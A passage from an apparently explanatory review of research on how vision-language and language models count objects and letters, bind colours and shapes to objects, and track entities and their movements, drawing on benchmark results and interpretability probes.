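Even so, the gap is large, and it doesn't come only from failing to find things. For groups in which a model had counted the appearances exactly, Lu and colleagues combined its accuracy on the other three families into one score. People scored 99.49, Gemini 3.7 Flash 73.00 and GPT-6 Astra 51.89. The models made these mistakes even though the prompt told them to distinguish appearances from physical objects. Because the prompt included that instruction, the test doesn't show which unit a model would choose without it.

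### When a smaller error is a worse one

Gemini 3.7 Flash had a higher relative error when counting objects (27%) than when counting appearances (20%). Its average absolute error alone would make it look better at counting objects, because it was off by 2.0 for objects and 2.7 for appearances.

The two measures give conflicting results because there are usually more appearances than objects. One photograph shows a single die with six reflections. Reporting six appearances instead of seven is a 14% error, while reporting two dice instead of one is a 100% error, though both counts are off by one. Because the same miscount produces a larger relative error when the correct number is small, a higher relative error for objects doesn't prove that a model fails to match reflections with the things they reflect.

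Many of the errors must have a cause other than failed matching, because models count objects about as badly when each appears once as when some appear two or three times. Gemini 3.7 Flash's relative error was 27.6% in groups where each object appeared only once, 26.6% where some object appeared twice, and 26.3% where one appeared three times. It rose to 32.5% only with four or more appearances, and the average for all 40 models followed a similar pattern. Other possible causes include overlooking objects and wrongly dismissing a reflection as a copy. MiniCPM-V 4.6 wrongly dismissed a reflection in a photograph of two potted plants and a mirror showing three. It assumed that the mirror showed each visible plant once, so it reported four appearances instead of five.

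### Sharper pictures and related questions

Lu and colleagues tested whether more detail would help Qwen3.8-27B. When they raised the limit on the image's longer side from 512 to 4,096 pixels, the relative error fell from 28.4% to 19.9% for appearances and from 38.0% to 32.4% for objects. The share of groups the model got entirely right rose from 5.4% to 7.4% at 1,024 pixels, then stopped improving.

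Asking all the questions about a group together helped much more. The overall score rose from 28.84 to 40.17, and the share of groups with every question answered correctly more than tripled, from 7.37% to 23.96%. The relative error for objects fell from 32.4% to 26.3%, and the error for matching fell from 44.7% to 33.4%. Counting appearances barely improved, and performance on questions about how each object was seen got slightly worse.

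One explanation is that the model could often count either unit but needed the contrast between questions to tell which one each question was about. "How many times does a cat appear?" is easier to interpret next to "How many different cats are there?" But the questions also contain hints, since asking how many reflections a single cat has suggests that it might have several. The answers constrain each other too, because there can't be more cats than appearances. To separate these explanations, a tester could show the model the related questions but ask it to answer only one. The result comes from a single model, so it is worth repeating on others.

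### Telling a wrong unit from poor counting

Another photograph in PhysCount shows a pair of pink sandals in front of a mirror, so the two shoes make four appearances. Gemma 4-31B answered that there were three different shoes. Four would have suggested that it counted appearances, and one that it counted pairs, but three fits neither. The model listed the positions of three sandals in its written reasoning, so it seems to have counted at least one reflection as a separate shoe and missed one of the four appearances.

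A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a tester might have the model mark each object as it counts. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, let nine models place numbered tags on a picture and see the result. They then compared the tags with the objects' known positions to identify errors. An omission is an object without a tag, a duplicate is a second tag on the same object, and a phantom is a tag not close to any object. In one photograph of 25 apples, a model placed 24 correct tags and answered 24, so its error was one omission.

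The study used mostly simple objects, such as dots and apples, so it didn't test whether models count the wrong unit, but tags could reveal that too. The table shows how different mistakes could look if a tester asked "How many shoes are there?" about the sandals.

| What the model does | Where its tags go | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the shoes correctly | One on each shoe | 2 |
| Counts appearances | One on each shoe and each reflection | 4 |
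| Counts appearances but misses one | On three of the four appearances | 3 |
| Counts one shoe twice | Two on one shoe, one on the other | 3 |
| Counts pairs | One on the pair | 1 |
| Misses a shoe | One on a single shoe | 1 |

The tester would need to record where the reflections are, because otherwise a tag on a reflection would look like a phantom. The last two rows are also hard to tell apart with only one pair of shoes, but with five pairs, one tag per pair would be a clear pattern. Broken forks would similarly show whether a model counts whole objects or pieces. Image generators have struggled with prompts about parts and fractions. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) found that the best of 12 generators scored 50.6% on these prompts, where guessing would score 50%.

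Tags are useful only if the model can point accurately. The next table gives Jia and colleagues' results for four of the models. The middle columns show mistakes per 100 objects, and the last column shows how often the model's answer matched its number of tags.

| | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Answer matched tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 88.5% |
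| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 51.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5 left most objects without a correct tag, but it gave the exact count for 72% of the dot pictures when asked only for a number. Its tags often landed far from their targets, and a tag that misses badly produces both a phantom and an omission. Its tags are therefore better evidence of how accurately it places them than of what it counted.

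The tags seem to determine the answer for models that point well. In one check, the researchers secretly removed a correct tag after the model's first round of tagging. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of trials, and its final answer usually matched the number of tags it could see.

Tagging is more useful for finding mistakes than for preventing them. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, it clearly improved only one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. It lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on dots by 30 percentage points.

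A tester should also check how high a model can count before using its counts to work out which unit it counted. Jia and colleagues measured the largest number of dots each model could count exactly at least 80% of the time. It was 3 for Grok 4.20, 6 or 7 for five other models, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So when Gemini 3.7 Flash makes mistakes in PhysCount, where objects appear about 11 times per group on average, it is unlikely to be because it can't count that high. The harder part is probably finding and matching objects in a cluttered photograph.

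### Counting only the objects that fit a description

A model that counts the right unit can still include the wrong objects. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* with MIMO-Bench, a set of crowded pictures with many objects of the same kind. A typical question is how many throw pillows are on the purple sofa closest to the windows. Besides recognizing pillows, the model has to find the right sofa and ignore the pillows elsewhere.

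Counts earned partial credit for being close. On real photographs, people scored 87.7 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 56.7. When nothing in the picture matched the description, the models answered zero only a third of the time. The rest of the time, they must have counted something that didn't match, which is a mistake about what the description refers to.

When 14 objects matched the request, the models' counts were about 10 too low on average and never exactly right. The models may have missed objects, wrongly excluded some, or counted several objects standing together as one. Tags could show which of these happened, but the number alone can't.

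MIMO-Bench also compares counts over a whole picture with counts in smaller regions. InternVL3-38B scored 20.0 on whole photographs and 49.0 on regions, which suggests that it could pick out the objects but struggled with a large scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.7 on whole photographs and only 24.2 on regions, so it may have had trouble working out which region the question meant. These comparisons are weak evidence because the whole-picture scores may come from as few as six questions. Each question earns credit in steps of a tenth, and nearly all of those scores are multiples of one sixtieth of full marks.

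### Finding every object but giving the wrong number

A model can also detect every object and still give the wrong number. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. The training pictures had at most 49 black stones, but the model also learned the words for larger numbers by counting up to 99 characters in text. It was always right on pictures with up to 49 black stones and always wrong on pictures with 50 or more.

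The researchers then trained a probe to detect from the model's internal activity whether each square had a black stone. Adding up the probe's outputs gave the correct total for up to 120 stones. The model also used this information, since blocking the activity for up to five stones lowered its answer by exactly the number blocked. It could also judge whether a picture with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters. It was right over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represented the stones and had some sense of their quantity but couldn't turn that into the right number word.

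This shows that a model can get the count wrong even when it is counting the right unit. But the researchers had made each stone the same size as one image patch, so the model never had to group several patches into one object. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would treat a cup that covers thirty patches as one object.

### Counting letters when the input is tokens

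Text raises a similar problem, because people count letters but a language model receives tokens. Barolo attributes models' past failure to count the r's in "strawberry" to tokens. Leading models now count them correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that they already did so in November 2025, but that small changes to the question, such as adding an extra r to the word, could still cause errors. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the original question. The trick questions are a year old and the researchers picked them because they caused errors, so they don't show how often current models fail.

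In a more recent test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters scored at least 90% on most short tasks, such as counting the letters in a word or checking whether it contains a given letter. Smaller and older models do much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models including Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters about as accurately as random guessing (33%).

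The way a word splits into tokens doesn't seem to fully explain why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, on strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models made more mistakes when the letter they were counting occurred more often, with an average correlation of −0.31 between accuracy and the number of occurrences. The number of tokens in the string hardly mattered, with an average correlation with accuracy of only −0.05.

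This weakens the simple explanation but doesn't rule out a role for tokens. A word that is a single token gives a model no more direct access to its letters than a word split into three. Tokens also mattered more when Uzan and Pinter asked where in a word a letter occurred. GPT-4o was less accurate when the letter was inside a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25.

Larni and colleagues argue that tokens matter for counting too. When models without extended reasoning counted all the letters in an English word, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. But words with more tokens usually also have more letters to count. Their comparison with random strings of the same lengths is better evidence. Random strings split into more tokens, with about 1.9 letters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words. Only 25 of 197 comparisons across all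 the tasks showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This suggests that having more letters in each token can make the tasks harder.

Models have information about the letters inside their tokens. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 16 models and compared them with simple predictions based on a word's length and which letters it contains. The probes beat these predictions at identifying the first letter in all 16 models. At counting letters, they beat them in only 2 models, but the simple predictions were already right 68% of the time. On a redesigned counting task, where the simple predictions were right only 40% of the time, the probes did better in 14 models.

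None of this settles whether a model that miscounts letters is using the wrong unit. Suppose "strawberry" reaches a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The word has three r's, but only two tokens contain an r, so a model that counted those tokens would answer two. Such a model would make more mistakes when a letter appeared more times in a word, because more of its occurrences would share a token. That fits Uzan and Pinter's main finding, and the models they tested did tend to undercount. But both results also fit a model that counts letters and misses some.

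A model that miscounts the r's in a word may be counting tokens that contain an r, or it may be counting letters and sometimes losing track. A tester could distinguish these by comparing words of the same length with two r's, some with both r's in one token and others with the r's in different tokens. If the model counts tokens, it should answer one for the first group and two for the second. If it counts letters, it should do about equally well on both.

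## Probing whether a model keeps each object's features together

A model can correctly count the cups and plates on a table and still mix up their colours. If asked for the red cup, it might bring a blue one because it detected something red and something cup-shaped and combined them wrongly. Keeping track of which features belong to which object is called binding, and psychologists call the question of how a brain does this the binding problem.

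The usual example is a picture of a red square and a blue circle. Its features are red, blue, square and circle. If the shapes swap colours, they become a blue square and a red circle, but the list of features stays the same. A model that stored only this list couldn't tell the two pictures apart. The list also fits five other pictures, such as one that adds a red circle to the original pair. A list of objects does distinguish the original picture from the swapped one, because they have no object in common.

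People also make binding errors when they have to answer quickly, such as reporting a red square when the picture showed a green square and a red circle. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always detected a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. But when they looked for a green L among red L's and green T's, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The first task was just as crowded, so crowding alone can't explain the drop. The models had trouble when the other objects shared the target's features.

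### Do two patches belong to the same object?

One way to look for binding inside a model is to check which patches of an image it groups together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. They trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activity for two patches whether both belong to the same object. They took the correct answers from the object outlines in the ADE20K dataset.

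Such a probe has to compare the patches, because adding up evidence from each one can't work. Suppose an additive probe gives every patch of one mug the score *a* and every patch of another mug the score *b*. Two patches from the first mug total 2*a*, two from the second total 2*b*, and one from each total *a* + *b*. The mixed pair always falls exactly halfway between the other two, so no cut-off can separate it from both. The most accurate probe multiplies instead:

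P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here x and y are the activity for the two patches, and W₁ and W₂ select the parts of that activity to compare. The constant b shifts the score, and σ converts it into a probability.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table shows how many of that simple rule's errors the real probe avoids.

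| Model | What it learned to do | Probe accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match different views of an image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the category | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

All four are vision transformers, so the design alone doesn't produce the signal. How a model learns seems to matter a great deal.

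The signal reflects more than category. In a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, the probe got better at telling even the identical cars apart through DINOv2's middle layers. In later layers, it treated all the red cars as one object. This may help explain why segments from DINO models sometimes merge two similar mugs.

To test whether the binding signal affects performance, Li and colleagues shuffled it among the patches of each image and retrained a system that outlines objects from the model's activity. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the score for outlining categories fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. Giving each patch the average signal for its true object instead raised the first score to 37.0% but slightly lowered the second, to 43.6%. This is roughly what one would expect if the signal distinguishes objects of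 the same category, such as two cars. But the method assumes that the probe separates binding from other information, such as texture, and shuffling may have damaged that information too. Li and colleagues say they have not established that binding causes better performance.

### Which colour goes with which shape?

A model could group the right patches and still lose track of which colour belongs to which shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a model's activity reveals about the combinations in a picture. They start with the uncertainty about which objects are present and subtract the uncertainty that remains after reading the model's activity:

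binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

O is the list of objects in the picture, Z is the model's activity, and H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Each test picture showed 18 objects, chosen from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Without information from the model's activity, the uncertainty about which colours go with which shapes is 39.9 bits. DINOv2-Large produces a summary token for the whole image and a token for each patch. Using the summary token, the best probe reduced the uncertainty to 20.6 bits, so that token carried 48.5% of the binding information. With all the patch tokens, 3.1 bits remained, and the share rose to 92.2%.

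Probes on the summary token were much better at identifying which colours and shapes were present than at identifying which colour went with which shape. They identified the colours and shapes about as well from the summary token as from the patches. The summary token is therefore closer to a list of features, which would be the same for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle.

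These percentages are lower limits, because a better probe might find more. Huang and colleagues doubt it would find much more in the summary token, since a very large probe recovered 48.5%, compared with 44.9% for a far smaller one.

Vision-language models usually receive the full set of patch tokens. If such a model calls a blue cup red, it may well have received the correct pairing of color and object, and the mistake may have happened afterwards.

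### Binding IDs in language models

The same problem arises in text. Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. The model must connect Bob with Thailand, not just know that the text mentions two people and two countries.

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models keep track of which country goes with which person by using binding IDs, which work like matching tags. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. The tags don't depend on the particular names or countries. To find Bob's country, the model selects the country whose tag matches his. Inside the model, each tag is a list of numbers added to the numbers that represent the word itself.

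If this is right, swapping the tags should make the model swap its answers, placing Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's activity and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that matched the text.

| Tags swapped on | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
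|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most persuasive because doing both swaps restored the original answers. If the swaps had merely damaged the model's activity, doing both should have made the answers worse. Random changes had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's position information so that the two people, or the two countries, gradually traded places. The answers barely changed, which suggests that a binding ID isn't simply a location in the text. The IDs do reflect order, though, with one for the first pair and another for the second.

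### When order is not enough

Two pairs are an easy case. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models also use other methods when a text contains more than two. A positional mechanism selects a pair by its place in the list, such as the second. A lexical mechanism selects the pair that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to the answer word.

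The researchers separated the three by copying activity from one text into another. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the activity at the last token of the second text, at a layer where the model has computed what to look up but hasn't yet retrieved it. They put that activity into the model as it processed the first text.

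| What the copied activity specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair (positional) | Jam |
| The pair containing Ann (lexical) | Ale |
| The word "pie" (reflexive) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it specified a group at the very beginning or end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Its signal was imprecise there, so the model often chose something from a neighbouring group. These figures come from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, but the same pattern appeared in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

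The other two mechanisms partly make up for this. The lexical one matters most when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive one when it comes first. These models process text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the activity for "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea". A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50).

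Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler text also weakened the lexical mechanism, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Suppose a user pastes in a long list of files and their owners, then asks a model to delete Priya's file. If these findings carry over, mistakes should be most common when Priya is in the middle of the list, and the model should tend to delete the file of someone listed next to her. The model would be misreading the request even though there is no mismatch between what it and the user count as a file.

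### Position IDs in pictures

Vision-language models seem to tag objects by their location in the image. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, which the model had to describe. The model's activity first encoded where that object was, and contained its colour and shape only in later layers. The researchers call the location signal a position ID.

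The test used pictures of four objects. When the position IDs of two objects were swapped in the layers that retrieve features, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The pixels hadn't changed, so the model was using the position ID to look up the colour.

Position IDs were weaker when many objects shared colours or shapes, which is also when models make more binding errors. To try to repair those errors, Assouel and colleagues averaged the model's activity over pictures in which few objects shared these features and the missing object was in the same place. They then put this average into the model while it processed a picture in which many objects shared features. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly.

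| Grid of objects | Little sharing | A lot of sharing | A lot of sharing, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak position IDs cause some of the errors. Something else must also go wrong, because the model still made many mistakes even with a clear signal of the object's position. The repair isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know where the missing object was to choose the right average.

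Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that most of the location signal in the five models they studied came from the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. The signal extended beyond the objects themselves, since a probe trained on patches showing the left, middle and right objects could also read those positions from strips of empty background.

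When Cui and colleagues exchanged only the patch activity for the left and right squares, the model's answer didn't reliably change. It did when they also exchanged the activity for the strips of background around the squares, so the signal marks a region of the picture more than the object itself.

Strengthening this signal across the whole image also corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's mistakes about objects' relative positions in ordinary photographs, and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Random changes corrected 10% and 13%, respectively. The researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph, which inflates the results, but accuracy still improved when they chose it using other photographs.

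### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid binding errors by attending to objects one after another. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained models to do something similar. The models write down each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before answering.

Researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to point and another to answer directly. In one task, the copies had to find a particular coloured letter among 50. Both were almost perfect when the target appeared once, as in training. When it appeared several times, which should be easier, only the copy that pointed still did well. The other had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only on pictures like those in its training.

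Counting gave a similar result. After both copies trained on pictures with up to 10 objects, the direct copy's accuracy fell to 0% on pictures with more, while the pointing copy still did well. Versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before pointing to it, did worse than the pointing copy, so the benefit didn't come just from writing a longer answer.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but this conclusion applies to artificial pictures of letters and simple shapes. With real photographs, pointing helped with larger counts, but both copies of the model struggled even with the counts they had trained on.

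The training itself also matters. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL did very badly when the researchers simply told it to point and count. Similarly, Jia and colleagues had models tag objects without training them to do so and found a clear improvement on photographs in only one model.

### Are these indices object files?

Binding IDs and position IDs resemble object files in that each is an index kept separate from the features attached to it. In the experiments with letters in moving frames, viewers could update the letter while keeping the same file. Feng and Steinhardt found something comparable in text. When they replaced the model's activity for Alice's country with its activity for another country at the same position in a different text, the model connected the new country with Alice. Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs with Pylyshyn's theory that people use visual indexes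 to keep track of objects regardless of what they look like.

An object file follows its object as it moves, but these experiments don't show that a position ID does. They used still pictures, in which each object stays in one location. If a cup slides from left to right in a video, a tag meaning "left" fits it only at the start, so the model would need another way to represent that it is the same cup.

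*Who Says What* (2026) reports that models that process both sound and images index what people say by the order in which they speak, and connect that order with where each person appears. A model could use this to identify the third speaker as the person on the left. The finding doesn't show that the model would keep track of the third speaker if everyone changed seats.

To look for something closer to an object file, a tester could show the model a video in which someone puts a key in one of two identical boxes and then slides the boxes past each other. If the model can say which box holds the key, the tester could swap the internal activity that seems to index the boxes and check whether the model now names the other box.

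These experiments also don't show how a model decides what gets an index. The objects were separate shapes or names, so it was clear what counted as one object. Pictures of broken forks would be more informative. If a model gave each half of a fork its own index, it would be dividing the scene as most young children do, even if it bound every colour correctly.

### Information a model holds but doesn't use

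In the experiment with coloured squares, a probe could read each square's position almost perfectly from that square's patches, but swapping those patches didn't reliably change the model's answer.

A model can often answer incorrectly even when a probe can read the correct answer from its activity. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen model had to say which of two objects was closer, in pictures where their vertical positions suggested the wrong answer. The researchers could read the correct order from the model's activity for the objects in 99.0% of cases, but the model answered correctly in 42.8%.

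Something similar happens with counting when a picture contradicts a familiar number, as a drawing of a five-legged dog would. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen models gave the familiar number instead of the correct one. A probe partway through the network had favoured the correct count in 62.5% of these cases for the larger model and 49.8% for the smaller, before later layers shifted to the familiar number. A tester who saw only the final answer might conclude that the model had never detected the fifth leg.

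A model can contain information in a form it can't use, and CLIP is an example. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained probes on CLIP's image representation that identified the objects in two-object pictures with 96% accuracy. But when CLIP matches pictures with captions, it often behaves as if it had only a list of features, and confuses a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle. Uselis and colleagues think this happens because the image and text sides each learned a different, complicated way of representing combinations.

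This doesn't seem to be a basic limit of such models. When Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes, the models learned to identify combinations they had never seen, as long as the training covered enough others. With 125,000 possible objects, training on 30% of them wasn't enough, but training on 40% gave nearly perfect results.

If a probe finds that a model has linked "red" with the correct cup, the tester still has to change that link and see whether the model picks a different cup. If it picks the same cup, the tester may have changed a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, as happened with the squares. It is worth trying other patches and layers before concluding that the link doesn't affect the choice.

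## Probing language models for entities and categories

A language model that reads a team's messages may see one file called both "the budget" and "Q3_final.xlsx", and two different files both called "the report". It may also read that someone has since moved one of these files. Before it can carry out an instruction about a file, it has to work out which names refer to the same file, which files only share a name, and what has changed. Binding each name to the correct folder and owner isn't enough, because a model could do that and still not recognize that two of the names refer to one file.

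### Shared names and multiple names

"Oxford" can mean a city, a university or a town in Mississippi, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' internal activity reflects which names refer to the same entity, meaning a particular person, place, organisation and so on. The researchers used GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, and about 160,000 sentences that mention roughly 7,900 entities. These models process text from left to right, so the researchers gave them each sentence twice and recorded the activity for the name in the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence once.

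For each entity, the researchers averaged the activity over all its mentions to find a centre. They then assigned every mention to the nearest centre, which gave one cluster per entity. For example, if the activity for each mention were a single number, three mentions of the city of Oxford might have the values 1, 2 and 6, and three mentions of its university might have the values 7, 8 and 9. The centres would be 3 and 8. The city mention at 6 is closer to 8 than to 3, so it would end up in the university's cluster.

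| Entity | Values in its cluster | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| University | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Purity, which is analogous to precision, is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity. Inverse purity is analogous to recall. It is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster. The F1 score combines the two:

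F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity ÷ (purity + inverse purity)

Averaged over levels of difficulty, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that several entities share, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the researchers grouped the data by name for one and by entity for the other. Context helped the models tell apart entities that share a name. In Llama-2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32, and mentions of Georgia the country separated from mentions of Georgia the US state. The model still had difficulty with names that look nothing alike, scoring only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

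All these scores come from activity compressed to 20 numbers per mention. Llama-2 7B normally uses 4,096, but its F1 score with 20 was 0.90, only 3% lower than with all of them. Sakata and colleagues conclude that information about identity occupies a small part of the activity in early layers. They also compressed the activity because random numbers scored almost perfectly when there were thousands per mention. Each mention helps to determine its own entity's centre, and with enough dimensions this is enough to make that centre the nearest one.

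The method uses the correct answers twice, to choose the 20 dimensions and to place the centres. It therefore shows that someone who already knows how many entities there are can recover them from the model's activity, but not how many the model would find by itself. That number matters when two names in a folder might lead to one file. The models could also have read about these entities many times in training, whereas a model is unlikely to have read about a particular user's "test copy".

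There is some evidence that these groupings affect what a model writes. Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in", using different names for the same organisation. It gave its most common answer 71% of the time when the names were similar and 39% when they were very different. But the model may also have learned less about an organisation's less familiar names, so the groupings may not be what made its answers inconsistent. In another test, the researchers inserted the activity for a name into a question with two possible answers, such as San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, and was only slightly more accurate for entities with better-separated activity (a correlation of 0.18).

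A tester can also ask a model directly whether two phrases refer to the same entity, as in one task from *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how models follow a text. Developers of AI agents face the same question. *ContextFact* (2026) describes a memory system in which a model compares each new record with the things already in memory. The prompt includes a warning that different names may refer to one thing and similar descriptions to different things, and an instruction to create a new entry if the model can't reliably identify a match. This default makes the system more likely to record one file twice than to treat two files as one. Recording a file twice is probably the safer mistake if the next instruction is to delete something.

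### Following things that move

Besides knowing which object a name refers to, a model has to keep track of where that object has moved. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, had models read about objects in seven boxes. A typical text starts with a peach in Box 1, an apple in Box 0 and other things elsewhere. It then describes changes, such as putting a watch in Box 1 and moving the apple there, and the model has to say what Box 1 contains.

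A model could track what is in each box by updating a list of every box's contents after each sentence. The researchers looked for such a list in CodeLlama-13B by training probes on its activity just before it answered. Probes for the contents of the box in question were almost 90% accurate on the objects in the text, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The researchers also found no sign that the model worked through the changes in order from layer to layer. They conclude that it gathers the relevant statements once it knows which box the question is about, rather than keeping a running record. The larger Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, though a simple probe could miss a record in a more complicated form.

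CodeLlama-13B seems to handle the removal of an object by marking its name as removed everywhere, not just in the box it came from. When a text described someone removing a jar from Box 2, a probe could detect the removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number didn't change the model's answer, but erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again. Marking the name this way works as long as each name belongs to only one object, as it did in the original test.

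Tang and colleagues then wrote texts in which it shouldn't work. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. The table shows how often the models wrongly left an object out.

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes hold a pill, and someone removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| Someone is told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
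| Someone removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the pill example, erasing the removal signal at the object's name corrected about three quarters of the errors in both models, which is good evidence that the signal causes many of them. It is less clear how people would interpret these texts, because the researchers didn't test any. The text uses "the pill" for both objects, so a reader could think there is only one. Someone who hears "remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might also assume that the speaker named the wrong box, and remove the hat from Box 3.

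Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) compared models with people in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, and the models did very well. The texts were short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The reader has to say where the key is. The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest that people read had three objects in three places.

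The researchers recruited 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, the remaining people were right 75.3% of the time when they named the place and 79.3% when they chose between options. Accuracy at naming the place fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the hardest.

A model was counted as choosing correctly if it assigned a higher probability to a correct continuation of the story than to an incorrect one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 89.6% for the largest (12 billion). The version with 410 million parameters matched people's accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "rint" changed accuracy by no more than three percentage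 points, so the models weren't relying on knowledge of where people usually keep keys.

The small models' result is weaker evidence of object tracking than it seems. In several of Drożdż and Heilbron's examples, the incorrect continuation has the character take the object from a container the story never mentioned, so a model could reject it without following the object. Small models that hadn't learned to answer questions also did no better than chance when they had to name the place. Rejecting unmentioned containers doesn't explain the scores of the largest models, which were almost perfect at naming the place too.

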